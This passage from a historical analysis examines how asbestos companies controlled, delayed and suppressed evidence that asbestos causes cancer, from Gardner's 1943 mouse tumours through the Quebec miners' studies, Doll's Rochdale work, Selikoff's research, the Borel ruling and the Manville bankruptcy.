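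The Kaylo study ran at the same laboratory from 1946 to 1951. Too few of its animals were left by the end for the study to detect an effect that appeared so late. The laboratory killed those animals in batches, and if it had done the same with the mice, most of them would have died before the final months, when the ratio tripled.

Schepers saw abnormal growths in the Kaylo animals that looked like cancer, except that dust particles were still there and might have been provoking them. He says he would have called the growths early cancers if they had kept growing after the exposure ended.

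Schepers later used rats to test whether chrysotile could cause cancer without first causing asbestosis. Researchers at the laboratory already knew that six months of exposure to beryllium sulphate gave rats a predictable number of lung cancers within 18 months. To see whether chrysotile would increase that number, he exposed some rats to it before or after the beryllium. He killed them all at 18 months, before asbestosis could confuse the result. But each substance changed how the lungs reacted to the other, and the experiment was inconclusive.

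### Were the tumours malignant?

Scientists argued about Gardner's mice again in 1993, half a century after his report. In a letter to the *American Journal of Industrial Medicine*, the biostatistician Philip Enterline argued that Gardner had seen only adenomas that had arisen spontaneously. In the same volume, David Egilman and Harriet Hardy wrote that industry had manipulated the early animal research. Schepers replied to both in a 1995 article. He rejected Enterline's reading and objected to any suggestion that Gardner himself had been corrupt or incompetent.

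The tumours mattered in court because a manufacturer's duty to warn customers could depend on what it knew at the time. Egilman has argued that a history of who knew what should cover the companies' unpublished research, including animal studies, as well as the medical journals. On that view, a report that reached Johns-Manville in 1943 counts against the company even if no outside doctor could read it.

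Several people in the dispute had taken part in asbestos lawsuits. Egilman often testified for people suing companies. Schepers also became an expert witness, according to the History of Asbestos Podcast, and he held Gardner's original notes under a court order. Schepers says Vorwald spent almost three decades as an expert for the asbestos industry's defence. Their involvement in lawsuits is a reason to rely on Gardner's notes more than on anyone's summary of them, though it doesn't show that any of these people was wrong.

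The notes on mouse 5 don't support Enterline's view that all the tumours were adenomas. Enterline also argued that Gardner would not have applied to the National Cancer Institute if he had believed his own results. Schepers rightly answered that scientists often repeat work they believe in. Gardner could have thought that chrysotile probably caused the tumours and still wanted a control group before saying so in print.

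Some of Schepers's arguments are weaker. He writes that it makes little scientific difference whether chrysotile caused adenomas or malignant tumours, and that an adenoma "is also a cancer although not malignant". Doctors normally use "cancer" only for malignant tumours, and the difference matters a great deal in a strain of mouse that often develops adenomas. He also points to two guinea pigs from the same period whose lungs seemed to show early cancer, but guinea pigs in later inhalation experiments developed only benign tumours.

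Another pathologist could settle much of this by examining the original slides of the mice. Schepers says he saw the slides in 1949 and that some of the tumours were malignant, but that the slides were missing from the files when he returned about a month later.

*Dust diseases and the legacy of corporate manipulation of science and law* says that the link between asbestos and cancer was never a legitimate scientific controversy. That is hard to accept for 1943, when the scientist who found the tumours thought he needed another experiment. Kotelchuck, a critic of the industry, called the laboratory's work so poor that a US government institute later found it useless for setting an asbestos standard. Officials would have needed results at several dust levels to set a safe limit, and 11 mice in one room could not provide them. Such a study can still give good reason to suspect a danger.

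Later experiments supported Gardner's suspicion. *The Effects of the Inhalation of Asbestos in Rats* (1974) reported results that matched those in people in several respects. *Comparisons of the pathogenicity of long and short fibres of chrysotile asbestos* found three times as many lung tumours in rats that breathed long fibres as in rats that breathed short ones. Gardner's mice had breathed dust rich in long fibres. Tweedale and McCulloch recount in *Chrysophiles versus Chrysophobes* that a group at the International Agency for Research on Cancer concluded in 1976 that every form of asbestos caused lung cancer and mesothelioma. These findings make it more likely that chrysotile caused some of the tumours in Gardner's mice, but nobody could have relied on them in 1943.

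### What the evidence justified in 1943 and 1954

By 1943 there was other evidence besides Gardner's mice. Doctors had been reporting lung cancer in people with asbestosis since 1935. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* describes three German papers and an Austrian review from 1938 that linked the two diseases. The German researchers Nordmann and Sorge estimated that about 12 per cent of people with asbestosis might develop lung cancer. In a 1941 experiment, they also produced lung tumours in mice with chrysotile asbestos, apparently the first time anyone had done this with asbestos, according to Reeves and colleagues. In 1943 the German government made lung cancer eligible for compensation when the person also had any degree of asbestosis.

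According to Schepers's article, a lawyer for the mining companies brought Gardner the material on 11 cases of cancer among Quebec asbestos workers between 1944 and 1946. These cases should therefore not count towards what Gardner knew in 1943, although the article's summary says he had them by then.

The 1943 report gave good reason to suspect that chrysotile might cause cancer, and to run a proper experiment urgently. The case reports, the German mice and the cancer in mouse 5 all supported that suspicion. This evidence didn't establish that asbestos had given four out of five mice cancer, and it couldn't be used to estimate the risk to a miner, but it justified cutting the dust and checking how former workers had died while the new experiment ran.

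By 1954 the case was much stronger. In his report for 1947, Britain's Chief Inspector of Factories had found cancer of the lung or its lining in 13.2 per cent of people with asbestosis, ten times the rate for people with silicosis. British figures could not show by themselves which type of asbestos caused these cancers, because workers often breathed more than one. The second mouse study had tested chrysotile alone, in a resistant strain and with a control group.

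Anyone who saw Kaszer's statistics in 1954 could have concluded that chrysotile caused tumours in mice and very probably caused cancer in people. They would also have had good reason to doubt the recommended dust limit, because the mice developed tumours at about that level. A doctor who relied on published research could have read the British figures but would not have known about the mouse results.

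## How were the cancer findings kept out of print?

LeRoy Gardner left a manuscript on his asbestos experiments that reported the mouse tumours. A journal published a version without the tumours in January 1951, more than four years after he died. Under their 1936 agreement with the laboratory, the asbestos companies could decide what it published, and at least one of them wanted the paragraph on tumours deleted.

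### From Gardner's manuscript to the 1951 paper

After Gardner's death, Edward Packard ran the laboratory for a time and sent the manuscript and the animal records to Kenneth Lynch, a South Carolina pathologist, for editing. Lynch had co-written one of the first American reports of lung cancer in a person with asbestosis and was also a research consultant to Raybestos. Schepers writes that Lynch recommended publishing the manuscript unchanged, and that the laboratory's board set aside money to print it as a memorial. Lynch was puzzled when Arthur Vorwald, the next director, seemed unwilling to release the cancer data.

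Schepers infers that Lynch agreed with Gardner's diagnosis, reasoning that a leading pathologist would have corrected a serious mistake about which tumours were malignant. Lynch may well have agreed, but an editor could also have left the passage alone to let readers judge it for themselves.

The laboratory's report "Asbestos Pneumoconiosis", dated 30 September 1948, discussed tumours in paragraph 92, under the heading "Neoplasm", a medical word for any abnormal growth, benign or malignant. On 22 October Vandiver Brown, Johns-Manville's chief attorney, sent a copy with his comments to Keasbey & Mattison, another sponsor. Five days later he invited its representative to a lunch meeting about the report in the Johns-Manville board room on 11 November.

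Keasbey & Mattison (1948) replied on 28 October. The writer fully agreed with Brown's comments and reminded him that the report was confidential and belonged to the companies that had paid for the experiments. He wanted it to cover only animals, with a separate report on human asbestosis later. He called the tumour experiments "inconclusive" and wanted all of paragraph 92 deleted.

He had read the report closely. The findings he considered most significant were that long fibres did the damage, probably by mechanical irritation, and that tuberculosis in animals breathing the dust spread for a while but usually then healed. He also made a technical point about how to measure dust. So when he objected to the tumour paragraph, he was not trying to suppress the whole report.

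The letter is good evidence of what one sponsor wanted. Brown had probably made similar points, though the letter doesn't repeat them. Because the letter predates the lunch, it can't show what the companies agreed there.

In 1951, Vorwald and his colleagues Thomas Durkan and Philip Pratt published a 43-page paper in the *Archives of Industrial Hygiene and Occupational Medicine*. According to Schepers, they copied Gardner's descriptions almost word for word but did not mention the mouse cancers.

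By June 1950 the three authors were describing their text as the first complete survey of the whole investigation. They had confined it to animals and promised a separate report on people, as Keasbey & Mattison had asked. They reported that the mice's lungs had not scarred but left out the tumours, so mice appeared to tolerate asbestos fairly well.

Schepers believes that the manuscript lay untouched until his questions in 1949 and 1950 prompted an executive to get it published. But Brown and a correspondent had written to each other about Vorwald's report in July 1949, and that October the correspondent asked Brown whether he had heard when and where it would appear. At least some people in the industry seem to have been waiting for the report, so Schepers may overestimate his part in its publication.

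### Was the tumour result too weak to publish?

Keasbey & Mattison gave a respectable reason for the deletion, and a careful journal editor might have cut the paragraph too. Gardner's mouse experiment was small and had no control group, and Gardner himself had apparently advised Brown to leave cancer out of the 1943 report.

But scientists can publish a weak result and say that it is weak. Vorwald and his co-authors did this with tuberculosis. Of the 40 guinea pigs infected just as the dust exposure began, 17 died of pneumonia within two years. Results in the rest varied widely, so the authors wrote that they could draw only tentative conclusions. They still included the experiment, and Keasbey & Mattison had listed the tuberculosis finding among the most significant in the report. The paper could have included a similar paragraph on the tumours that stated the experiment's weaknesses and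 called for someone to repeat it.

Doctors would have had a use for the unpublished findings. *Asbestosis and Cancer of the Lung* (1949), an editorial in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, cited the German mouse experiment as support for a link between asbestosis and lung cancer. Of the German mice that survived, 20 per cent had developed squamous cell cancer, which began in the lining of the airways. Mice that get lung cancer without any exposure usually have adenocarcinoma, which begins in the air sacs. The editorial took the difference as a sign that something specific had caused the German tumours.

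By that reasoning, Gardner's mice were weaker evidence than the German ones because their clearest cancer was an adenocarcinoma. Readers would still have learned from them that a second laboratory, using the same mineral, had also found tumours.

Holding back a preliminary result is easier to defend if someone promptly runs a better experiment and publishes the results whatever they are. The nine companies did not do this. The Quebec Asbestos Mining Association eventually paid for the second mouse study, but that study began only in 1951, eight years after Gardner's first warning.

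When Schepers became director in 1954, he took the study's final risk ratio of 5.7 to Vorwald, who had left with the slides and records. He urged Vorwald to publish both the ratio and the human cancer cases the laboratory had collected, since Vorwald's contract with the sponsor no longer bound him. Vorwald published neither before he died in 1976.

Schepers gave the mining association the statistics, but neither he nor the association published them. He does not say that the association forbade publication in 1954, and he did publish the Kaylo experiment in 1955. Without the slides he could not have identified the kinds of tumours the mice had, but he could have reported the ratio and the missing records. This experiment also stayed unpublished, although the sponsors' 1948 argument about weak evidence did not apply to it.

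### The Quebec cancer cases

Much of what is known about the early cancer cases among Quebec's asbestos workers comes from Schepers, who wrote about them 45 years later. In 1949 he was a South African doctor on a fellowship in New York, and his government was considering compensation for workers with asbestos cancers. It already knew that two types of asbestos, amosite and crocidolite, caused cancer. But the region's industry in another type, chrysotile, was new, and none of its mill workers had been exposed for more than four years. The government asked Schepers to find out what the Americans and Canadians knew.

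Anthony Lanza, one of his professors, sent him to Saranac Lake for three months. There he found Gardner's mouse slides and a file labelled "Quebec Asbestos Workers", which contained nine cases of lung cancer and two of mesothelioma. Vorwald offered no explanation for them.

Schepers then went to Quebec and met Kenneth Smith and Paul Cartier, the doctors who ran the two clinics for asbestos workers. They knew of only six lung cancers among about 6,000 current employees and did not think their asbestos caused cancer. The 11 cases at Saranac astonished them. Ivan Sabourin, the mining association's chief attorney, told Schepers that he was the lawyer who had brought the cases to Gardner, in confidence. He had since collected several more cases of men who died of lung cancer after retiring. He was keeping track of the cases because workers had begun to press for compensation.

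The doctors looked after men who were still working, while the lawyer kept the records of men who fell ill after they left. Because the disease took a long time to appear, the lawyer was more likely to see the pattern.

Schepers combined the two groups, which made 17 cases, and thought this was a large number for so small a workforce. He was probably right. According to national statistics, about seven per 100,000 Canadian males died of lung cancer each year in the early 1940s. At that rate, about four of 6,000 men would have died of it in ten years. The comparison is rough, because the miners were all adults and nobody knows how many retired men there were or how many years the cases covered. These problems are less likely to account for the two mesotheliomas.

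When Schepers returned to Saranac and found the mouse slides gone, Vorwald scolded him for discussing the data with the Canadians and said he had himself been reprimanded for showing it to "a foreigner". This baffled Schepers, because the Canadians represented the association the laboratory advised.

Back in New York, Schepers complained to Lanza about the secrecy, and Lanza took him to see Brown. Brown had the original of Schepers's thesis, which was also his report to the South African government, and asked him to withdraw it. Schepers replied that he had already posted a copy to Johannesburg. He says that Brown immediately flew to South Africa to retrieve it from the Department of Mines, and that this only made the officials more interested. Soon afterwards, Smith wrote a report that briefly mentioned 11 cancers, including two mesotheliomas. Schepers assumes that Smith wanted to announce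 the cases before news of them came back from South Africa.

This account comes from one participant, Schepers, who testified late in life, after he had become an expert witness, and who is at the centre of nearly every event he describes. His account of the Quebec cases is specific, and Smith's report of the same number of cancers supports it, as long as Schepers has described that report correctly. His account of the flight is weaker, because he did not make the journey and does not say how he learned what happened in South Africa. He also had no proof of who took the slides, or why.

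### The 1957 study of Quebec miners

In 1956 Smith and Cartier suggested that the mining association should commission a study of lung cancer in its workers. The association hired the Industrial Hygiene Foundation of America, in Pittsburgh. Braun and Walmer (1957) reported the results to the association that September in *An Epidemiological Study of Lung Cancer in Asbestos Miners*.

Critics had a fair complaint about the earlier research. Most of it relied on cancers found in autopsies, and doctors don't choose bodies for autopsy at random. One British pathologist had found lung cancer in 17 of 121 people with asbestosis, but other doctors had sent him those cases because they looked unusual. To measure the risk, researchers needed to follow a whole workforce, including the men who stayed well.

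Braun and Walmer studied every man employed in the Quebec towns of Asbestos or Thetford Mines in 1950 who had at least five years of exposure. They found 6,091, lost track of 133, and followed the other 5,958 through 1955. In that time 187 men died, nine of them from proved lung cancer and three from suspected lung cancer. The proved cases gave a rate of 25.5 deaths per 100,000 men a year, compared with 22.5 in the rest of Quebec. They concluded that the miners' death rate from lung cancer was not significantly higher than normal.

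This was true, but the study was too small to be reassuring. At the age-specific rates they used for Quebec, about six of the miners would have been expected to die of lung cancer. Nine did, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval from about a third below the normal risk to nearly three times it. With the suspected cases included, the miners had about twice as many deaths as expected.

The men were also mostly young. Two-thirds were under 45, and 70 per cent had worked in the industry for less than 20 years. In 1955, the British epidemiologist Richard Doll had found ten times the usual risk of lung cancer among asbestos workers with at least 20 years' exposure. Braun and Walmer objected that Doll had studied only 113 men, none of them miners. Both points were correct, but Doll's men had had time to develop the disease.

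Braun and Walmer went further and wrote that lung cancer did not seem to become more common with longer exposure, which they called "strong evidence against the carcinogenicity of asbestos". Their own tables give little support to this:

| Years of employment | Men | Proved lung cancer deaths | Deaths per 100,000 men a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–9 | 1,795 | 0 | 0 |
| 10–19 | 2,398 | 1 | 7 |
| 20–29 | 922 | 3 | 54 |
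| 30–39 | 603 | 5 | 138 |
| 40 or more | 240 | 0 | 0 |

The rate rises steeply with length of employment, up to 39 years. Some of the rise must be due to age, since men who had worked longer were older. The paper put great weight on the fact that there were no proved cases among the 240 men with the longest service, but even at Quebec's rate for men of 65 and over, a group that size would have a more than one in four chance of no lung cancer deaths in six years.

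The comparison with the rest of Quebec is also weak because lung cancer was much more common in Montreal than in the countryside. Rural miners could therefore have had an unusually high rate without exceeding the provincial average. Megantic, the county that includes Thetford Mines, had nearly twice the rate of eight rural counties the authors chose for comparison.

All 12 men with proved or suspected lung cancer smoked. Braun and Walmer concluded that cigarettes were a far more important cause than asbestos. They were right to take smoking seriously, but about four in five of the miners smoked, and 12 cases were too few to rule out asbestos as a second cause.

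### What became of the asbestosis finding

The most awkward result in the 1957 report was a higher rate of lung cancer among men with asbestosis. Of the 32 men who had died with recorded asbestosis, four (12.5 per cent) had proved lung cancer, compared with five (about 3 per cent) of the 149 others whose cause of death was known. The difference was statistically significant, and Braun and Walmer wrote that the results suggested a miner with asbestosis was more likely to develop cancer.

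They then argued that the connection was probably false. Clinic records showed asbestosis in far fewer miners than other studies would predict, so doctors had presumably missed many cases. If 20 of the dead men without lung cancer had also had undiagnosed asbestosis, lung cancer would have affected four of 52 men with asbestosis and five of 129 without, and the difference would no longer be significant.

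This is a serious argument, because most of the proved lung cancers had been confirmed by autopsy or surgery, when a pathologist could also see scarring, while many of the other men never had an autopsy. But even after the authors moved 20 men, lung cancer was about twice as common in men with asbestosis. The authors recommended that an independent reader examine all the workers' X-rays, which would have shown how many cases the clinics had missed.

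A version of the study appeared in a medical journal the next year. Daniel Braun was again an author, this time with David Truan, the statistician who had helped to plan the research. According to Schepers, *Lung Cancer in Asbestos Miners* (Braun and Truan, 1958) reported 19 cancers. The 1957 report had also counted 19 proved cases since 1940, along with ten suspected cases, one of them a mesothelioma, and four living men who probably had the disease.

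Industry critics Egilman, Connolly and Fehnel write in *Exposing the "Mystery" of ABC* (2002) that Braun and Walmer deleted "all references to lung cancer" between the two versions, before presenting their results. That can't be literally true of a paper about lung cancer in miners. The charge makes more sense if it refers to the finding about men with asbestosis. Braun and Walmer had already explained why they distrusted that finding, so they could have published it with their reasons and let other scientists judge.

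Schepers makes a different criticism, that the study covered only working miners and missed cancers that appeared after retirement. This is partly right. Braun and Walmer did trace men who retired between 1950 and 1955, using death certificates and, in the town of Asbestos, insurance records. But they left out everyone who had retired before 1950, the men who had first been exposed longest ago. Schepers says that by 1958 Saranac had more than 70 cancer cases missing from the published total. This figure is hard to check because nobody published a list of the cases.

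### Five methods of suppression

The cancer evidence stayed out of print in several different ways. Some of them left clues in the published papers, and others left none.

| Method | Example | What a reader could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion | The 1951 paper left out Gardner's mouse tumours | Nothing, without an earlier draft |
| Delay | Gardner's experiments took more than four years to appear after his death, and the second mouse study never did | Nothing until publication |
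| Narrowed scope | The Saranac paper covered only animals; the miners' study covered six years and mostly young men | The limits, if the authors stated them |
| Excluding retired workers | The miners' study began with men employed in 1950 | The rule, but not the deaths it left out |
| Keeping researchers apart | Braun and Walmer apparently did not know about the Saranac cases or the second mouse study | Nothing, because the authors did not know either |

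Only deletion requires somebody to remove a result that is already written. The other four can happen for innocent reasons. Laboratories are often slow to publish, especially after a director dies, and a study of current employees is easier to run because their records are in one place. A careful reader of the 1957 report could have objected to the men's ages or the missing retirees and asked for a longer study. Braun and Walmer themselves recommended continuing the study.

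Keeping researchers apart is harder to correct because honest scientists can then publish misleading results. Braun and Walmer played down the German mouse experiment, arguing that no other investigator had duplicated it. This was defensible on the published evidence. That March, Lynch had reported lung tumours in mice exposed to asbestos, but according to Schepers his paper did not say whether they were malignant. In 1958 Braun and Truan cited the 1951 Saranac paper, but they could not have learned from it that Gardner's mice had tumours. The association that hired them had paid for the second mouse study and, according to Schepers, had received the final statistics.

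Braun and Walmer also found it "somewhat surprising" that there was no record of a lung cancer death at Asbestos before 1950. They had not seen the file at Saranac or the cases of retired men that Sabourin had been collecting, which might have made this less surprising. Schepers thinks Sabourin had no reason to tell them. In their foreword, Braun and Walmer thanked Sabourin and Smith for their "very great assistance" in arranging the research.

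## How did the evidence become public, and how much time was lost?

The sponsors could stop the Saranac Laboratory from publishing, but not a British government inspector, a South African hospital or an American trade union. Between 1949 and 1965, researchers outside the American industry showed that asbestos caused lung cancer and mesothelioma and harmed many people who had never worked in an asbestos factory. Lawsuits later made the companies' own files public.

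### Deaths reported to the British government

In his report for 1947, Britain's Chief Inspector of Factories stated that of 235 people who had died with asbestosis since 1924, 31 (13.2 per cent) also had cancer. *Pott and the prospects for prevention* (Doll, 1975) gives the figure for silicosis as 91 out of 6,884 (1.3 per cent).

The comparison with silicosis made the result hard to dismiss. Pathologists were more likely to examine a man with chest trouble if his widow might get compensation. This could exaggerate the cancer rate, but it applied to silicosis too. Silicosis also seemed to have little effect on cancer risk. In *A Further Study of the Incidence of Cancer of the Lung*, Kennaway and Kennaway cite autopsies of South African miners in which about 0.7 per cent had lung cancer, whether or not they had silicosis.

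In the British figures, nine of the 107 women with asbestosis had lung cancer, which was rare in women at the time. The size of the risk was less certain. In 1951 the pathologist Gloyne reported lung cancer in 14.1 per cent of his asbestosis cases and 6.9 per cent of his silicosis cases, a ratio of two to one instead of ten to one.

The government collected the reports of these deaths, so it did not need a company's permission to publish them. But the figures covered only people already known to have asbestosis. Measuring the risk to asbestos workers in general still required an employer's records.

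### Doll's study of the Rochdale factory

In 1953 Turner Brothers Asbestos gave Richard Doll access to such records. The company ran a textile factory in Rochdale, in northern England, and belonged to Turner & Newall, Britain's largest asbestos group. According to *A study of lung cancer mortality in asbestos workers* (Greenberg, 1999), the company's own analyses had been reassuring, and it asked Doll to deal with persistent claims that its workers were getting lung cancer.

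Doll followed 113 men who had worked for at least 20 years in the dusty parts of the factory, and compared their deaths with those expected from national rates. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* reports that 39 of the men had died, compared with about 15 expected, and that 11 had died of lung cancer, compared with 0.8 expected. Microscopic examination confirmed all 11 lung cancers. Chance would produce 11 or more such deaths in only about one in a billion studies. Doll estimated the risk at about ten times normal, though with so few deaths it could have been anywhere from about 7 to 25 times.

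According to Greenberg, the company made determined attempts to dissuade Doll and the journal's editor from publishing the paper, but both resisted, and it appeared in 1955. The company could have refused to give Doll the records, but it apparently had no agreement like Saranac's that let it forbid publication once he had used them.

It may still have influenced what he wrote. Tweedale (2007), in *The Rochdale Asbestos Cancer Studies and the Politics of Epidemiology*, used the company's archive to compare Doll's drafts with the published paper. Doll's revisions suggested that dust regulations introduced after 1931 had eliminated the lung cancer hazard at Rochdale. Some historians think he made these changes under pressure from the company. Doll and the statistician Julian Peto later found more lung cancers than expected among people who had started after 1933 as well, so the regulations had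 not eliminated the hazard.

In the 1970s the company made Doll and Peto agree not to publish without its approval. When Peto sent it a draft in 1977, the managers wanted him to delete a passage on how chrysotile reached the lining of the lung, or to call the idea speculative. The company could have refused approval, but a government inquiry had already heard his main findings in public, so a refusal would have been embarrassing. One manager thought it would do "more harm than good". Peto accepted some changes but kept the passage, and *The Lancet* published the paper in 1978.

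### Mesothelioma in South Africa

The evidence on mesothelioma came from patients who mostly did not work for asbestos companies. C. A. Sleggs, a doctor at a Kimberley hospital, noticed that some patients with fluid around their lungs did not get better on tuberculosis drugs, and that they all came to the hospital from the same direction. He sent them to Johannesburg, where tissue samples showed that 16 of them had mesothelioma. His colleague J. C. Wagner remembered seeing asbestos bodies in the lungs of his own first case, and suggested that asbestos might have caused all the cases.

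According to Doll's lecture, a link to asbestos seemed unlikely at first, because the patients included a housewife, a cattle herder, an insurance agent and an accountant. The doctors then asked where the patients had lived as well as where they had worked, and found that many came from the country's blue-asbestos mining district. They published their findings in 1960.

The hospital held the tissue samples and could question the patients itself. A mining company could have withheld its employment records, but the housewife and the accountant would not have been in them. Mesothelioma is also so rare that a cluster of 16 cases was strange enough to investigate without a control group.

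### Selikoff and the insulation workers' union

Irving Selikoff, a doctor at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, studied men who insulated pipes and boilers with asbestos. These men moved between employers, so one company's files, even if opened, would have covered only part of their history. Selikoff used their union's records, which identified members regardless of employer.

He presented his results, including an excess of cancer deaths, at a New York conference in 1964. In 1965 his group published a survey of 1,522 union members in the New York area. Almost half showed signs of asbestosis, and over 90 per cent of the men with more than 40 years in the trade had abnormalities. The wartime shipyard survey could hardly have found this, because 95 per cent of its men had been in the trade for less than ten years.

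Selikoff did not need the manufacturers' records, money or approval, so they could not keep his results out of print, though Tweedale writes that they smeared and harassed him. Selikoff criticised Doll's reassuring 1965 update on Rochdale, which included only 198 men with 20 or more years in the factory. He thought researchers needed to follow such men for at least 30 years to see the full effect.

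### *Borel* and the duty to test

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 to 1969. He blew dust out of his nostrils "by handfuls" at the end of the day. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and the other insulators told each other that it dissolved in the lungs. Doctors diagnosed him with asbestosis in 1969 and mesothelioma the next year. He sued eleven manufacturers and died before the trial.

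In *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation*, the manufacturers argued that nobody could have foreseen the danger to insulation workers until about 1968. Judge Wisdom (1973), writing for a federal appeals court, rejected this argument. The defendants' expert, Clark Cooper, had testified that it was fairly common knowledge in the 1930s that asbestos dust caused asbestosis. The jury had awarded $79,436.24, of which six companies owed $58,534.04 after four others settled.

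The court's reasoning mattered far more than the money. The court held a manufacturer to the knowledge and skill of an expert, so the company had to keep up with the science and was presumed to know what had been published. It also had to test its product without waiting for someone else to raise the alarm, and its research had to be "commensurate with the dangers involved". Even if a product was useful enough to justify selling it, the people who handled it had a right to know the risk and decide whether to accept it.

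None of the defendants had tested how their products affected insulation workers, or measured whether the dust exceeded the recommended limit. Johns-Manville had helped pay for the Saranac experiments, but those did not show how much dust a man breathed when he sawed insulation in a boiler room. Under *Borel*, a company that avoided such a test could still be liable for failing to warn of what the test would have revealed, so ignorance was a weaker defence.

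Borel won before the Simpson papers surfaced. Published research was enough to show that an expert would have recognised the danger of asbestosis, so he did not have to prove that any executive had hidden a result.

### The company papers

Other workers were still losing in court. The South Carolina lawyer Ron Motley found that juries believed companies' claims that they had only recently learned of the danger. Large manufacturers also said publicly that they had not known until Selikoff's 1964 study. In *New Data on Asbestos Indicate Cover-Up of Effects on Workers*, Richards (1978) compared this claim with the papers that Motley and other lawyers had obtained.

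According to a Reuters investigation of court secrecy, Motley found a public list of the evidence in another worker's case while searching a courthouse in Newark, New Jersey, in 1978. The list led him to a box of papers that had belonged to Sumner Simpson of Raybestos-Manhattan, and he got a court to make the company hand them over. They included letters between Simpson and Johns-Manville's lawyer about keeping asbestosis out of the press.

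In April 1978 a South Carolina jury decided against the family of a dead insulation worker. In August Judge James Price read the papers and ordered a new trial because he thought they would probably have changed the verdict. He also cited compensation claims that workers had made against the companies before 1964 as "compelling proof" that the companies knew even people who only used their products were in danger. The companies appealed. Dennis Markusson, a lawyer for Johns-Manville, denied that the papers showed any attempt to suppress medical knowledge and said that the medical files behind some of the old claims were incomplete.

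The evidence from company doctors is harder to dismiss. Kenneth Smith, a former medical director of Johns-Manville, testified in 1976 that the company's medical staff had suggested warning labels for insulation in 1951 or 1952. The company did not add them until 1964. Multinational Monitor (1987) quotes him as saying that if a label "would cut out sales, there would be serious financial implications".

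The Philip Carey Company, another of the *Borel* defendants, hired a medical consultant in 1963. He reported that the industry had recognised the link between asbestos and cancer but "chose to ignore and deny" it. The company ended his contract after he recommended warning labels and predicted lawsuits. It never put warning labels on its asbestos products, which it sold until 1969.

The papers also allowed workers to claim punitive damages, a sum added to compensation to punish a company for especially bad conduct. In a case before Judge Ackerman, Raybestos-Manhattan tried to defeat such claims, which relied on the Simpson papers and the minutes of a trade association. The court in *Borel* had considered what a competent manufacturer should have known, but these documents were evidence of what particular executives knew and what they did about it.

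The asbestos papers became public partly through luck, more than 40 years after Simpson wrote his best-known letters. Court rules at the time required lawyers to file much of their pretrial evidence publicly, and no order stopped Motley from sharing what he found. Reuters reports that since 2000 the federal rules have kept most of this material out of public court files, and that a judge today would probably seal papers like Simpson's if the company asked.

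### The Manville bankruptcy

Motley gave the papers to other lawyers, a reporter and a member of Congress. The industry had been lobbying for a bill that would have made the government pay some workers' claims. After congressional hearings on the papers, the bill stalled. By November 1978 the companies faced more than 1,000 lawsuits totaling over $2 billion.

Johns-Manville was still solvent when it filed for bankruptcy in August 1982, but thousands of people had sued it and many more would. People it had exposed in the 1960s might not fall ill until the 1990s or later. Bankruptcy paused the lawsuits and let a court arrange a trust to pay both current victims and those who did not yet know they were sick. Raybestos and scores of other companies later went bankrupt, and according to Reuters their trusts have paid out more than $30 billion.

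This was an enormous penalty, but it came 46 years after the sponsors signed the Saranac agreement. An executive who withheld a result in the 1940s could expect to retire long before anyone sued over it.

### How much delay did control of research cause?

A lack of research caused very little of the delay for asbestosis. Medical journals had described the disease before Borel started work, and the US Public Health Service documented it in asbestos textile factories in 1938. Borel breathed the dust for 33 years because the sellers never passed the warning on to him, and he testified that "if I had known I would have gotten out of it."

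The dispute is mainly about cancer. According to Greenberg, German scientists agreed by 1943 that asbestos caused lung cancer. American doctors could read the British inspector's figures in their leading medical journal by 1949, and Doll's 1955 study established the link for heavily exposed workers. A regulator or union that wanted to act had enough evidence to begin.

Events in Britain support this view. Doll's results were public, and his subjects worked in a British factory, so nobody could dismiss the evidence as coming from mice or from workers abroad. Yet Greenberg writes that it took another 20 years for the law to control asbestos specifically as a cause of lung cancer, and 25 years for workers with the cancer to become eligible for compensation, under very restrictive conditions. He thinks the company had overestimated how much the paper would hurt it. American officials were slow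 too. They wrote the recommended dust limit into the rules for government contractors in 1952, but according to *Dust diseases and the legacy of corporate manipulation of science and law*, nobody enforced it.

One more mouse experiment probably would not have changed much either. In his 1975 lecture, Doll listed 19 occupational cancer risks discovered since 1915 and thought that laboratory results had led to only four of the discoveries. Doctors usually noticed the sick workers first. But Doll's count may understate how useful laboratory work could have been, because experiments that sponsors kept secret could not have led anyone to a discovery. One of his four examples was vinyl chloride, which is used to make plastic. Doctors found a rare liver cancer in exposed workers within months of a report that the chemical caused the same cancer in rats. They would probably have taken longer to link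 asbestos to lung cancer, because lung cancer has other common causes.

*Dust diseases*, by contrast, blames the companies for the delay. Its strongest evidence concerns research that never took place. Wilhelm Hueper, a cancer researcher at the National Cancer Institute, complained in 1955 that lobbying by Anthony Lanza, the former Metropolitan Life doctor, had blocked his field studies of workers since 1951. The following year, Lanza dismissed a researcher at New York University who was interested in whether asbestos and other industrial materials caused cancer.

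Sceptics could then cite the missing research as a reason for doubt. When Dr George Trimble challenged a colleague, Johnstone, in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, Johnstone replied that there was no epidemiological evidence. The 1957 study of Quebec miners discounted the German mouse experiment in a similar way.

The dates give a rough idea of how much evidence was lost:

| Evidence the companies controlled | When it might have become public | Later public event | Gap |
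|---|---|---|---|
| Gardner's mouse tumours | 1943 | Lynch reports tumours in mice, 1957 | 14 years |
| X-rays of Johns-Manville's workers | 1946, when Gardner asked for them | Selikoff's survey of insulators, 1965 | 19 years |
| The second mouse study | 1954 | Experts decide to lower the recommended dust limit, 1968 | 14 years |

These are upper limits, because a study of the X-rays would have taken a few years and Gardner died six months after he asked for them. The second mouse study probably mattered most for regulation, because the mice breathed about five million particles per cubic foot. That was the recommended limit for American workers from 1947 until 1968, when the responsible committee decided to reduce it to two million. If the results had been public, the committee would have had to explain why a level that gave mice tumours was acceptable for people, though it might have answered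 that mice were a poor guide.

Events moved faster in the United States after Selikoff's work. Johns-Manville put warnings on its insulation in 1964. In 1970 newspapers reported on workers who had become ill from spraying asbestos onto new buildings, and Health PAC Bulletin's *Your Job or Your Life* (1973) credits this coverage with bans on spraying in New York, Boston and Chicago. Public concern about pollution and workplace safety was also growing, so Selikoff's work was not the only cause of these changes. But he had shown Americans that workers in their own country were ill, and Johns-Manville could have provided similar evidence from its X-ray files years earlier.

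Control of research therefore probably delayed good evidence about American workers by ten to twenty years. It probably delayed their protection by less, because Britain's experience shows that governments could ignore good evidence for a long time. Britain is an imperfect test, though, since Doll's paper had suggested that the danger at Rochdale was already over. Even a five-year delay would have mattered a great deal, because the United States was using hundreds of thousands of tons of asbestos a year.

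### Why ownership of the data mattered most

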